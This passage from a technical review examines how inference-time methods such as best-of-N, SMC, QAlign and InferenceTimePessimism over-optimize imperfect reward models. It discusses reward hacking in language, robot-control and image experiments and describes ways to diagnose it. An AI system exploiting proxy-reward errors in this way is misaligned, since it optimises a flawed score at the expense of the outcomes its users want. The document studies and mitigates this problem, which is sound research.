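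A search that finds the highest-scoring answer returns a bad one every time, even if the excess is only a hundredth of beta. The base model's probabilities then affect how long the search takes, but not which answer it returns.

### Best-of-N and its moving target

Faria and Smith make the contrast precise. They assume that the base model's rewards follow a mixture of bell curves, which fits their data, and show that best-of-N then roughly matches a tilted target whose temperature depends on N. If a single bell curve with standard deviation σ describes the rewards, their formula is

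beta(N) ≈ σ / [ a − (log log N + log 4π) / (2a) ], with a = √(2 log N)

This gives an equivalent temperature (beta) of 0.62σ for 16 draws, 0.37σ for 256 and 0.29σ for 4,096. The target keeps moving as the number of draws grows, but slowly, since going from 16 draws to 4,096 only about halves beta.

Best-of-N roughly matches a tilted distribution for typical answers, but not for rare ones. If our bad region's excess reward were 15 times the temperature of the tilt that corresponds to best-of-16, that tilt would give the region 99.7% of the probability, while best-of-16 itself can't give it more than 0.16%. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* also cautions that best-of-N with a finite number of draws need not approximate a tilted distribution.

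N therefore has two jobs in best-of-N. It decides how likely a good answer is to be among the candidates, and it decides how much opportunity the reward model's errors have to matter. Huang and colleagues bound the regret of best-of-N against a comparison policy by a term for each job. Up to constants, the bound is

regret ≤ R · C · log(R/e) / N + √(N · e²)

Here e is the proxy's root-mean-square error over the base model's answers. C measures coverage as the average ratio of an answer's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the base model, taken over answers from the comparison policy. The bound applies only if N exceeds C by a logarithmic factor.

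The second term follows because q(y) is never more than N · p0(y). The average squared reward error under q is therefore at most N times its value under the base model, e². The average size of the error is at most the square root of that average square, so it is at most √N · e. For the exact target, the same argument holds with exp(R/beta) in place of N. With R = 15 beta, the bound allows the error to grow by a factor of up to 1,800, so it is too loose to be useful.

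A numerical example shows how the terms trade off. With R = 1, C = 10 and e = 0.01, and ignoring the constants and the logarithm, the bound is 0.67 at N = 16 draws, falls to its minimum of 0.19 at about 159, and rises to 1.0 at 10,000. If the reward model is ten times as accurate, the best N increases to about 740 and the minimum drops to 0.04.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the growth with √N does occur, by constructing problems with good coverage in which the regret of best-of-N is at least of this order, up to logarithmic factors. Even with the best choice of N, its worst-case regret shrinks only in proportion to e^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves regret proportional to e. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, avoids the problem by using separate parameters for the two roles that N plays in best-of-N, and by using a different target.

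In their experiments, whether a large N helped or hurt depended on the reward model's quality. With Phi-3-Mini as the base model, taking the best of 8,192 answers on GSM8K lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model when OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, scored the answers. Accuracy rose by 13.1% with ARMO-RM, which has 7 billion parameters. A decline like the one with OASST shows that best-of-N over-optimized a bad reward, but not that more exact sampling does harm, because a larger N also changes the distribution that best-of-N targets.

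### Best-of-N in robot control

Robots are a useful comparison because a simulator can supply the true reward. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied robots that choose actions by scoring many candidates with a reward learned from human preferences. They prove a result close to Huang and colleagues'. If the scorer's error has standard deviation σ across N candidates, the error on the chosen candidate can be as large as σ√(N − 1). The guaranteed gain from taking the maximum is therefore the top score's lead over the average score, minus σ√(N − 1).

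For scores that follow a bell curve, the lead grows much more slowly than √N. If σ is half the standard deviation of the scores, the guaranteed gain, in units of that standard deviation, is about 0.16 for four candidates, −0.17 for 16 and −5.2 for 256. These figures assume the worst case, in which the whole error falls on the winner.

Bakshi and Bose found a similar turning point in experiments where a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer or slide a plate. Executing a single noisy copy of the trained action gave a true return of 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. Choosing the best of 16 copies with a verifier trained on 500 labelled pairs gave 530 and 375. With a verifier trained on 2,000 pairs, choosing the best copy beat executing a single one at every N they tried.

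They also strengthened the tilt while keeping the number of candidates fixed. A planner for a simulated running robot weighted 256 plans by the exponential of their scores and executed the average. When they lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01, the true return fell from 480 to 262 with a learned scorer, but rose from 884 to 980 with the true reward as the scorer. The learned scorer's errors, and how closely the planner followed them, must explain the difference.

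A second study from November 2026, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* by Khattar, Liu and colleagues, found a milder effect. It used a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. At each decision the model proposed up to 75 short action sequences, and a physics simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers then put known errors into the simulator. They added random noise of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects, or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands.

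Across all 60 tasks, best-of-N helped even with the faulty simulators. Going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of episodes that the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, and lowered the share with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. An accurate simulator raised safe completion to 49.8% and cut violations to 4.5%. The simulator errors removed about half of the possible gain in safe completion and most of the possible reduction in violations.

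Results did get worse on some groups of tasks as N increased. In one set of tasks near people, with an over-responsive simulated arm, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. When the robot had to hand over a soda can and the simulator misjudged positions, completion fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, and the soda can figures come from ten episodes per setting. The decline near people persisted when they ran 18 episodes per task instead of ten.

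They also looked for the mechanism in individual decisions. Using saved sets of 75 candidates, they discarded every action that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe and chose the highest-scoring of the rest. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75, the number of decisions where the chosen action was in fact unsafe rose from 95 to 161. Part of this increase may come from which decisions they counted. They left out decisions where the simulator predicted that every action would be unsafe, and there were 268 of these with five candidates but none with 75. These decisions are probably the most dangerous, and they enter the count only as the number of candidates grows. Under the two errors in the arm's response, where the number of decisions counted hardly varied, unsafe choices roughly tripled, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42.

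With 75 candidates, soft selection did better than taking the maximum. Its best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% with an under-responsive arm, and from 47.8% to 52.2% with an over-responsive one. Both results are above the 49.8% that hard selection reached with an accurate simulator. The gap is small enough to be chance, but a real gap would not be surprising, because the accurate simulator still looked only five steps ahead, so its score was also a proxy for finishing the task safely.

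### QAlign and the effect of voting

QAlign is the best-known attempt to use computation to sample from a fixed target. Faria and Smith tested it on GSM8K with a reward model trained for the task and up to 4,096 solutions per problem. Best-of-N had a lower error rate than QAlign for a while, but then its error rate began to rise while QAlign's kept falling. They repeated the comparison with the openly available Tülu3-8B-SFT and a general-purpose reward model, using 1,024 solutions per question on five test sets covering mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions.

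| Method | Uses the reward? | How it picks the final answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Yes | Highest score | 53.5% |
| Majority vote | No | Most common answer | 62.3% |
| Weighted majority vote | Yes | Most common answer, weighted by exp(r/beta) | 59.2% |
| QAlign | Yes | Most common answer in the chain | 67.1% |

Much of QAlign's 13.6-point lead over best-of-N could come from voting rather than from its fixed target. Best-of-N returns its top-scoring solution, while QAlign takes a vote among the solutions from its whole chain. (For open-ended answers, it picks the one most similar to the rest.) Plain voting, which doesn't use the reward model, beats best-of-N by 8.8 points.

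Weighted majority voting is the fairer comparison. It draws solutions from the base model, weights each in proportion to exp(r/beta), and adds up the weights for each final answer. This is importance sampling, a standard way to estimate averages under one distribution from samples of another. Faria and Smith show that weighted majority voting and QAlign estimate the same vote under p_beta, so the two would agree with unlimited computation. Any difference at 1,024 solutions must come from how well each method approximates p_beta, or from chance.

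QAlign beat weighted voting on all five test sets, by 0.3 points on general knowledge, 2.6 on GSM8K, 5.0 on harder mathematics, 5.4 on truthfulness and 25.9 on following instructions. Weighted voting can only reweight what the base model wrote, so a few high-scoring answers may hold most of the weight and decide the result. That would also explain why weighted voting scored 49.5% on following instructions, while plain voting scored 72.6%. If QAlign was closer to the common target, more exact sampling improved accuracy here even though the reward was imperfect. However, Faria and Smith didn't measure either method's distance from the target, and successive answers in QAlign's chain share text, so its 1,024 solutions contain fewer independent ones.

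A vote's accuracy also doesn't show how accurate a single exact sample would be. In the running example at beta = 1, the target gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. One exact sample is right 38% of the time, but a vote over many exact samples always returns B, the right answer. At beta = 0.5, where C has probability 0.66, one sample is right 27% of the time and the vote is always wrong. Voting helps when errors are scattered over many different answers or remain in the minority, but it lowers accuracy once the reward model has made a single wrong answer the most probable. QAlign's results suggest that the right answer remained the most probable on most of these questions, but they don't show that most samples from the reward-tilted distribution would be right.

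### Sampling and searching in mathematics

*Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) compares particle filtering, a form of SMC, with beam search. This is a more direct comparison of sampling with searching, since every reward-guided method in the paper uses the same step-checking reward model and a budget of 32 solutions. Puri and colleagues argue that a reward model often misjudges an early step, and that random resampling gives a correct solution with a poor first score some chance of surviving.

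On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, particle filtering was more accurate with all three base models that Puri and colleagues tabulated. It solved 79.3% against 76.2% with the smallest general model, and 87.7% against 86.9% with the largest mathematical one. Best-of-N solved 67.8% and 82.6%. This comparison has the opposite weakness to QAlign's. To match earlier work, Puri and colleagues let the reward model pick the top-scoring solution at the end of particle filtering too, so the procedure samples along the way and finishes with a search. The comparison therefore shows that randomness protects against wrong scores on partial answers, which is a sampling error, but it gives little evidence about a wrong score on the finished answer, which would mislead the last step in either method.

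Golowich and colleagues ran a similar comparison problem by problem, with 100 trials per method on each. SMC with 32 partial solutions was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the great majority of MATH500 problems, so its higher average does not come from large gains on a few problems. SMC again returned its highest-scoring solution at the end.

Their ten-problem test left out that last step and returned a random surviving solution. In this test, a larger divergence often went with higher accuracy. Golowich and colleagues conclude from this that, for such problems, theory should address whether a sampler covers some part of the target rather than whether it reproduces the whole target.

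This effect differs from the bad region, although in both a worse approximation gives better answers. The target in that test contained only correct solutions, so there was no reward error to amplify. Suppose half of the correct solutions to a problem use algebra and half use geometry. A sampler that returns only correct algebraic solutions is always right, yet its total variation distance from the target is 0.5 and its chi-squared divergence is infinite. A sampler that returns correct algebraic solutions 40% of the time, correct geometric solutions 40% and wrong solutions 20% is less accurate but closer to the target, with a total variation distance of 0.2 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.25.

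## How can one tell which error caused a failure?

A sampler that approximates its target poorly can give better answers than an exact one, either because the target is bad or because accuracy doesn't depend on covering the whole target. The answers look the same in both cases, so finding the cause takes an experiment. The simplest one holds the target fixed and changes only how closely the sampler follows it.

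### Changing only the sampler

1. Write down the base model with its settings, the reward and beta before looking at any results.
2. Run the sampler on the same prompts with increasing amounts of computation.
3. At each level, record the average proxy reward, the average true reward and an estimate of the distance from the target.

Soft best-of-N, sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) and QAlign are all suitable, because their targets stay put as computation grows. Plain best-of-N is not. In the three-answer example at beta = 0.5, where only B is good and the reward model overrates C, we can compute every quantity exactly:

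| Sampler | Total variation distance | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw from the base model | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Soft best-of-4 | 0.36 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Soft best-of-16 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.35 |
| Exact sampler | 0 | 1.59 | 0.27 |

Both rewards rise as the number of draws increases to four, so sampling error was lowering quality. Beyond four draws, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. This can only happen if the two rewards differ on the answers that the sampler now returns more often.

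A fall in true reward is not enough to blame the reward model. Suppose the proxy were perfect and the declared beta were 1. Best-of-4 would return B 76% of the time and an exact sampler only 54%, because best-of-4 tilts harder than the declared target does. Replacing it with the exact sampler would lower the true reward with no reward error at all, but the proxy reward would fall too. The two rewards therefore have to be read together:

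| Proxy reward, as the distance shrinks | True reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Sampling error was lowering quality |
| Rises | Falls | The target favours answers that the proxy overrates |
| Falls | Falls | The cheap sampler overshot the declared tilt, and beta may be too large |
| Falls | Rises | The cheap sampler overshot the tilt of a flawed reward |
| Rises | Stays level | Ambiguous |

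The last pattern can occur even when the objective error is large. In the example at beta = 1, the objective error is 0.16, but going from soft best-of-2 to an exact sampler still raises the true reward slightly, from 0.37 to 0.38, while the proxy reward rises from 0.69 to 1.06. The true reward could also stay level because the proxy carries no information about quality, or because the base model almost never produces good answers. If the estimated distance doesn't shrink, the experiment has not tested the sampler and supports no conclusion about the reward.

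Small changes can also be noise. With 500 prompts and one answer to each, a difference of up to about six percentage points between two success rates could easily be due to chance.

### Crossing the sampler with the reward

A second comparison resolves much of this ambiguity. It needs a trusted reward, one close enough to r* to stand in for it but too expensive for everyday use, such as expert grading. The designer runs a cheap and an accurate sampler with each reward, and judges all four sets of answers by the trusted reward. For the example at beta = 0.5, the average true rewards are:

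| | Tilted by the proxy | Tilted by the trusted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-4 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Exact sampler | 0.27 | 0.76 |

The top left cell is the current system. Moving down from it shows the effect of more computation with the same reward model, here a loss of 0.19. Moving right shows the effect of a better reward model with the same sampler, a gain of 0.15. The bottom right cell shows the result of following the right reward exactly. If that number were low, the problem would be the base model or beta, and neither more computation nor a better reward model would help much.

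The interaction is the difference between the sampler's effect in the two columns. More exact sampling lowers the result by 0.19 with the proxy and raises it by 0.15 with the trusted reward, so whether it helps depends on the reward. If the interaction were near zero, the designer could repair the sampler and the reward separately and add up the gains. The interaction is also the amount by which each repair's share of the total gain changes with the order of the repairs. Repairing the sampler first splits the total gain of 0.30 into −0.19 from the sampler and 0.49 from the reward, while repairing the reward first splits it into 0.15 from each.

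The two rewards need comparable scales. If the trusted reward runs from 0 to 1 and the proxy from −10 to 10, the same beta gives a much weaker tilt in the right-hand column, so a difference between the columns could reflect the strength of the tilt as well as the quality of the reward. One remedy is to rescale the trusted reward until both exact targets have the same KL divergence from the base model.

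*Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance* (2017) used a design close to this one. It took pairs of translation systems and had the weaker system's model choose from the stronger system's list of candidate translations. If the weaker model then chose better translations than it had found alone, the paper attributed the improvement to search errors in the weaker system. But the list could also have hidden a model error by leaving out bad translations that the weaker model would have preferred. Comparing the weaker model's scores for the new and old translations would distinguish the two explanations, since a search error requires the model to score the new translation higher.

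The robot experiment by Khattar and colleagues comes closest to a full two-by-two comparison, with one candidate or 75 and an accurate or faulty simulator. With one candidate, the scores don't affect which action is chosen, so both simulators have the same baseline. More candidates improved safe completion with the accurate simulator, but with a faulty one they could erase that gain and increase safety violations. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen actions' predicted reward also exceeded their reward in an error-free simulation by a wider margin. However, the experiment used plain best-of-N, so adding candidates changed the target as well as the sampler.

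Once an experiment suggests that the objective is at fault, constraining the output can help locate the problem. After Stahlberg and Byrne found that exact search often returned empty translations, they required its translations to match the length of beam search's. On the 48% of the test set where they could run this, both methods scored 37.0, so the remaining search errors hardly mattered once length was fixed. Banning only very short translations worked less well. Many outputs then clustered just above the minimum length, because the objective favored short translations in general, not only empty ones.

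### Bounding the distance from the target

Real answer sets are too large to enumerate, but one can bound the distance using the normalising constant Z. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for language models that uses two SMC estimates to bound log Z from above and below.

The lower estimate comes from ordinary runs. The product of the average weights in a run, Ẑ, equals Z on average. When a quantity varies, the average of its logarithm is less than the logarithm of its average, so the mean of log Ẑ over many runs is at most log Z. The gap grows as Ẑ varies more between runs.

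For the upper estimate, Zhao and colleagues include one exact sample from the target among the particles. Every resampling step keeps at least one copy of that sample's opening, while the other particles evolve as usual. Including the sample tends to raise the weights, and the mean of log Ẑ over such runs is at least log Z.

The two gaps have an exact meaning. The lower one is the KL divergence of an ordinary run from a planted run, counting every particle that either generates, and the upper one is the divergence in the other direction. Looking only at the answer that SMC returns cannot increase either divergence. The distance between the two estimates is therefore at least

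KL(q ‖ p_beta) + KL(p_beta ‖ q)

where q is the sampler's output distribution. By Pinsker's inequality, if the estimates differ by G, the total variation distance is at most √G / 2. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 takes a G of 0.04 or less.

In the three-answer example at beta = 1, log Z is 0.77. With one particle, the lower estimate is the average of r under the base model, 0.50, and the upper estimate is the average of r under the target, 1.06. With two particles and no intermediate resampling, SMC becomes soft best-of-2, and the estimates tighten to 0.60 and 0.94. Their difference of 0.34 implies that the total variation distance is at most 0.29, well above the actual distance of 0.19.

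Zhao and colleagues tested the bounds on a small story-writing model. The target included only stories that a classifier considered more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws to produce exact samples, and importance sampling from the base model generally found no qualifying story. With enough particles, SMC with learned partial scores brought the two estimates together. When those scores were also used to choose each token, this took orders of magnitude fewer particles.

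Zhao and colleagues also used estimates of log Z to measure KL divergence in each direction for other methods. In a similar task with a smoother target, a model fine-tuned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had the lowest KL(q ‖ p_beta), 0.98, against 1.11 for their method. In the other direction, KL(p_beta ‖ q), PPO had the higher value, 1.32 against 1.07. The first divergence averages over the sampler's answers and the second over the target's, so the second is more sensitive to target answers that the sampler rarely produces.

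Running a sampler in both directions is an older idea. Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, used it to check Bayesian software on simulated data, where the parameters that generated the data are already an exact sample from the posterior. They also gave a protocol for checking whether results on simulated data carry over to real data. Exact samples are similarly available in a few language model tasks. To test a sampler that fills in the start of a text given its ending, one can generate a whole text and cut it in two, and the original start is then an exact sample. When the target is a tilt by a learned reward model, exact samples must come from rejection sampling, which is practical mainly on prompts where the tilt is mild and sampling is already easy.

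Ranking samplers does not require exact samples. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) estimates log Z − KL(q ‖ target), or a lower bound on it, for each method. Since Z depends only on the target, a higher exact value means the sampler is closer to the target. But when only lower bounds are available, one method may rank higher just because its bound is tighter.

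Golowich and colleagues considered using the lower gap but chose prompt switching instead, for three reasons. The gap can greatly overstate the distance, they could not use it to compare SMC with their other baselines, and they had too few particles to approximate the whole target distribution.

### Why a sampler that misses a region can look accurate

The most common checks on a sampler use only its own answers. Suppose a sampler for the three-answer target at beta = 1 never returns C but returns A and B in the right proportions, 42% and 58%. The importance weight of an answer, p0(y) exp(r(y))/q(y), is then 1.42 for both. Equal weights give a perfect effective sample size, yet the sampler is missing 34% of the target's probability. Its estimate of Z is always 1.42, while the true value is 2.15.

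*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) gives an extreme example of this, in which a sampler reproduced only one of the eight well-separated bell curves in a 16-dimensional mixture. Its effective sample size was about 99% of the maximum, even though it missed 87% of the target. Trained samplers that had found two of the eight curves had effective sample sizes between 91% and 97% of the maximum.

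Lower bounds on log Z can also hide the fact that a sampler misses part of the target. If a sampler misses a share M of the target but is perfect on the rest, its lower bound is too low by −log(1 − M). Missing half of the target lowers the bound by only 0.69, and nobody can detect that shortfall without knowing log Z. Blessing, Jia and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend upper bounds in *Beyond ELBOs*. These bounds average over samples from the target and become very large when the sampler gives such samples almost no probability.

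Comparing estimates of Z can also miss errors. Xu proves that if a sampler reaches every region but in the wrong proportions, its estimate of Z is still correct on average. In his tests, the comparison showed nothing missing while as much as 64% of the target's probability was in the wrong places. Effective sample size is sensitive to this error, so the two checks complement each other.

Neither check can prove that a sampler is accurate. Xu proves that after any finite number of evaluations, an unqueried region could still hold almost all of the target's probability. His test finds regions a sampler has missed by following gradients, which works for continuous targets but does not carry over directly to text.

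Exact samples from the target are the best protection, but it takes about 300 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing a region that holds 1% of the target's probability. Rejection sampling produces exact samples only if its upper limit on the reward is correct. If a designer estimates this limit from 1,000 base-model answers, a region with base probability 0.0001 will be missing from them about 90% of the time. If the rewards in that region are much higher than those in the 1,000 answers, the supposedly exact samples will contain far too few answers from it.

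### Measuring the objective error

The objective error is the difference between two exact targets, so a designer can estimate it without running the sampler. The designer draws many answers from the base model, scores each with both rewards, and takes two weighted averages of the true reward, one with weights proportional to exp(r*/beta) and the other with weights proportional to exp(r/beta). The first average minus the second estimates T(p_true) − T(p_beta). This works only when the weight is spread over many answers, and it does not cover regions that the base model's draws missed.

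*Steered Not Stirred* separates the two errors in practice. Its method uses a learned combination of several rewards that take little compute to approximate a "gold" reward that takes much more. It estimates from unsteered samples how far the combined reward's target lies from the gold one, and evaluates the steered samples separately. In the main image experiment, a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. Only seven of the 19 tasks had enough effective samples for a reliable reference.

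On those seven, a plain average of the low-compute rewards gave a target slightly closer to the gold target than a combination learned from gold scores did (KL divergence of 0.44 against 0.47). But the samples steered with the average were further away, with an image-feature distance of 0.060, against 0.032 for the learned combination and 0.068 for no steering. The sampler probably followed the learned combination better, though the two distance measures are not directly comparable.

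Measuring distance by scores can be misleading, because it is much easier to match the target's scores than its texts. In the paper's language experiment, steering harder with a learned combination brought the distribution of gold scores closer to the target's, but eventually moved the texts themselves further from the target than unsteered texts were.

Every version of this measurement needs a stand-in for r*. Checkable answers are the safest choice, since a program can verify a number or run a test suite, but they cover a narrow range of tasks, and a correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning. A gold reward model, which Khalaf and colleagues used, covers more tasks, but the measurement then misses any error the gold model shares with the proxy. Suppose the gold model in the three-answer example gives C a reward of 1 instead of 0. At beta = 0.5, exact sampling raises the average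 gold reward from 0.40 to 0.93 but lowers the average true reward from 0.30 to 0.27.

Held-out judges are scorers not used for steering. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026) steers an image generator with one reward model and checks the images with others, on the reasoning that hacking one reward should lower related scores. A held-out score will usually look less impressive than the steering reward, because selection favours answers that the steering reward happens to overrate. The informative comparison is between the held-out judge's scores for steered and unsteered outputs.

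### Images that the reward accepts and other judges reject

*When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward*, a case study from 2026, applied several such judges to the Meta Flow Maps sampler. The generator starts from one ImageNet class, such as pandas, and a reward model pushes the image towards a text prompt that names another class. The study covered 50 class-prompt pairs, ranging from similar to very different.

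When the class and the prompt were similar, steering worked. In the panda-to-lion case, a held-out classifier gave the result an 81% probability of being a lion. When they differed beyond a certain point, the steering reward, HPSv2, still scored the images 0.34, close to its score for images whose class matched the prompt, but two held-out classifiers gave the prompted class a probability of only about 14%. ImageReward, another model of human preferences, scored the images −0.71, against 0.30 for matched ones, and a separate image model placed them far from typical images of either class. The pattern was the same with PickScore as the steering reward.

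The judges' agreement is good evidence that HPSv2 overrates these images. It is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent judges would be, because all four have related pretraining and the study treats them as proxies. A wrong score on a finished image is a flaw in the declared objective, so the study does establish the kind of flaw that can lead to objective error.

It does not establish that the tilted target favours such images. That target multiplies the reward factor by the generator's own probability, and images unlike either class are probably very rare under a generator that draws pandas, so an exact sampler might almost never return them. The steering method may have pushed the images into regions where the target has little probability, which would be a sampling error that exposed a reward error. This is plausible because the sampler follows gradients of the reward.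 Meta Flow Maps reports that one gradient-based version worked best when large gradients were rescaled, and a sampler modified in this way is not guaranteed to follow the declared target.

The generator may also be a cause. If it can hardly produce the prompted class when conditioned on another, tilting by even a perfect reward would fail. The comparison with matched images can't rule this out. The 14% may even be an improvement, since an unsteered image of a panda would presumably almost never pass for a very different object.

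The study also added a classifier's score to the reward, which preserved more of the original class but lowered the steering reward. This shows that the outputs respond to a change in the objective, but they would do so whether or not the sampler was accurate. A more informative test would be to draw a large set of unsteered images for a few of the distant pairs and reweight them by the reward. If images that the judges reject held much of the weight, the failure would come from the target. If they held little, and the effective sample size was large, the failure would come from the steering.

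## Can a more cautious target limit the damage?

If bad answers come from errors in the reward, sampling the same target more accurately will not help. The developer can collect data for a better reward model, or keep the reward model and change how much weight the target gives to high-scoring answers. Under the exponential tilt, every additional beta of reward multiplies an answer's weight by e, about 2.7, even if the reward model is wrong about that answer. Several recent methods limit the influence of extreme scores, so that a developer can use more computation without increasing the effect of reward errors.

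### A weight that grows linearly with reward

InferenceTimePessimism, the algorithm of Huang and colleagues, keeps the proxy reward but replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared one. Its target maximises

E_q[r(y)] − beta · ½ Σ_y p0(y) ( q(y)/p0(y) − 1 )²

The sum is the chi-squared divergence of q from p0, and the factor of ½ is a convention.

This divergence limits how much a reward model's errors can grow. If e is the proxy's root-mean-square error over the base model's answers, its average absolute error over answers from q is at most e · √(1 + χ²). A designer who knows only e can't tell which answers the proxy overrates, but the penalty steers the target away from distributions where the average error could be large. Reinforcement learning researchers call this principle pessimism.

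The solution is

q(y) = p0(y) · max(0, (r(y) − t)/beta)

where the constant t makes the probabilities sum to 1. Answers that score below t get no probability. If no answer scores that low, the weight simplifies to 1 + (r(y) − m)/beta, where m is the average proxy reward under the base model. An answer that scores 3 beta above average then becomes four times as probable, whereas exp(3) is about 20.

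The algorithm has to estimate t, because the exact value depends on every possible answer:

1. Draw N answers from the base model and score them.
2. Find the t for which max(0, (r(y) − t)/beta) averages 1 over these answers.
3. Compute M = (R − t)/beta, the largest weight that any answer could have, where R is the maximum reward.
4. Draw up to N new answers. Accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by M, and return the first one accepted.
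5. If the procedure accepts none of them, return one more draw from the base model.

Step 2 needs only a sorted list of scores. The algorithm solves for t as if every answer counted, then drops the lowest scores until the result is consistent. In experiments, Huang and colleagues reused the first N answers in step 4 and returned the highest-scoring answer if they accepted none.

### The bad region again

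The region of bad answers has base probability 0.0001, and the reward model scores it 15 beta above all other answers. The exponential target gives this region 99.7% of the probability. The linear target multiplies its probability by about 16, to 0.16%. Best-of-16 has the same limit, but the linear target's limit holds however many answers the procedure draws. The linear target also makes rejection sampling practical, with 16 draws on average instead of 9,970. The error bound above allows the proxy's average error to grow by a factor of about 100 under the exponential target, but by only 1% under the linear one.

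| Excess reward of the region | Exponential target | Linear target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 beta | 1.5% | 0.06% |
| 15 beta | 99.7% | 0.16% |
| 150 beta | 100% | 1.5% |

Using the same beta for both targets does not make them directly comparable, because beta multiplies a different penalty in each objective. With only two levels of reward, either target can change only the region's share of the probability, so a linear target with a beta about 665 times smaller would also give the region 99.7% and be identical to the exponential target. The table does show how sensitive each target is to an error of unknown size. Tripling the excess from 5 beta to 15 beta takes the exponential target from nearly harmless to nearly always wrong, but less than triples the region's share under the linear target.

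With three levels of reward, the targets differ even when their average proxy reward is the same. In the running example, where only B is a good answer and the reward model overrates C, the linear target at beta = 0.5 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.60 and 0.40, for an average proxy reward of 1.40. An exponential target with the same average needs a beta of 0.63 and gives B a probability of only 0.33. The linear target reaches that average by giving no probability to A, the lowest-scoring answer, while the exponential target puts more probability on C. But the linear target is not safe at every setting, because it always returns C when beta is 0.1 or below.

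Like the N-times limit, the linear weight restrains good answers just as much as bad ones.

### The regret bound and what "scaling-monotonic" means

Let C be the coverage measure from best-of-N's regret bound, which is large when the base model rarely writes what a better policy would. For a large enough N, Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of InferenceTimePessimism is, up to constants, at most

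√C · e + beta · C + e²/beta

The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too little. They balance at beta = e/√C, where the whole bound is proportional to √C · e. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Sampling takes roughly R/beta draws, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas rejection sampling from the exponential target can need a number exponential in R/beta.

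With R = 1, C = 10 and e = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the best beta is 0.0032. The bound for InferenceTimePessimism is then about 0.09 with about 320 draws, compared with 0.19 with about 159 draws for best-of-N. If beta is ten times too large or too small, the InferenceTimePessimism bound rises to about 0.35. The designer therefore needs some idea of e and C, which may differ from prompt to prompt.

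Huang and colleagues call the algorithm scaling-monotonic because, for a fixed beta, the bound holds for every N above the required minimum. N determines only how much compute the algorithm uses, and beta determines how cautious it is, so a developer can tune beta and then make N as large as the compute budget allows.

The term suggests more than the theorem proves, because if the algorithm beats its bound at a small N, its true reward can still fall as N grows, though not below the guaranteed level. Like InferenceTimePessimism, soft best-of-N has separate settings for N and beta, and its output settles as N grows. But InferenceTimePessimism settles on a target with a useful guarantee, while soft best-of-N may settle on one that returns a bad answer 99.7% of the time.

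### Results on school mathematics

The GSM8K experiments compared InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-N at N = 8,192. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the base model with the weakest and strongest of four reward models.

| Base model | Reward model | InferenceTimePessimism | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | OASST | +0.9% | −5.6% |
| Llama-3-3B | OASST | +5.2% | −4.4% |
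| Mistral-7B | OASST | +4.2% | −12.1% |
| Phi-3-Mini | ARMO-RM | +12.4% | +13.1% |
| Llama-3-3B | ARMO-RM | +29.7% | +30.5% |
| Mistral-7B | ARMO-RM | +53.2% | +63.7% |

With the weak reward model, the more cautious target turned a loss into a small gain, although the gain for Phi-3-Mini is within the margin of error. With the strong one, Mistral-7B did about ten points worse under the cautious target. Huang and colleagues found that, on one problem, ARMO-RM gave its highest scores to correct answers. For such a problem, picking the highest-scoring of enough draws always gives a correct answer, so a more cautious target can only lower accuracy.

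The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism because the table uses its best beta but fixes best-of-N at a very large N. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that best-of-N performs about as well when N is well chosen. They also found that a range of beta values reduced the decline at large N, but avoiding it entirely usually took some tuning. In these experiments, the main advantage of InferenceTimePessimism was therefore to make a large N safer rather than to improve peak performance.

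### Tuning the tilt with labelled answers

A designer who can get true-reward labels for some answers can keep the existing selection rule and find the strength at which it stops helping. HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, does this for best-of-N, soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson. It takes a set of answers with both proxy and true scores and converts each proxy score to a percentile. It then estimates how fast the average true reward changes with selection strength and finds the strength at which that rate is zero. For soft best-of-N with a fixed N, this is the temperature at which the true reward and the proxy percentile have zero covariance among the returned answers.

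In the earlier toy example, the true reward is proportional to x^12 · (1 − x) for a proxy percentile x. Under best-of-N, the average true reward is exactly proportional to N/((N + 12)(N + 13)), which peaks at N = √156, or about 12.5. The average is 0.19 for a single draw, 0.68 for 12 or 13 draws, and 0.32 for 80 draws.

In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments with small learned proxies, the tuned settings reached the peak true reward and avoided the decline that followed. When a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best lambda for soft best-of-N was zero, which chooses a candidate at random.

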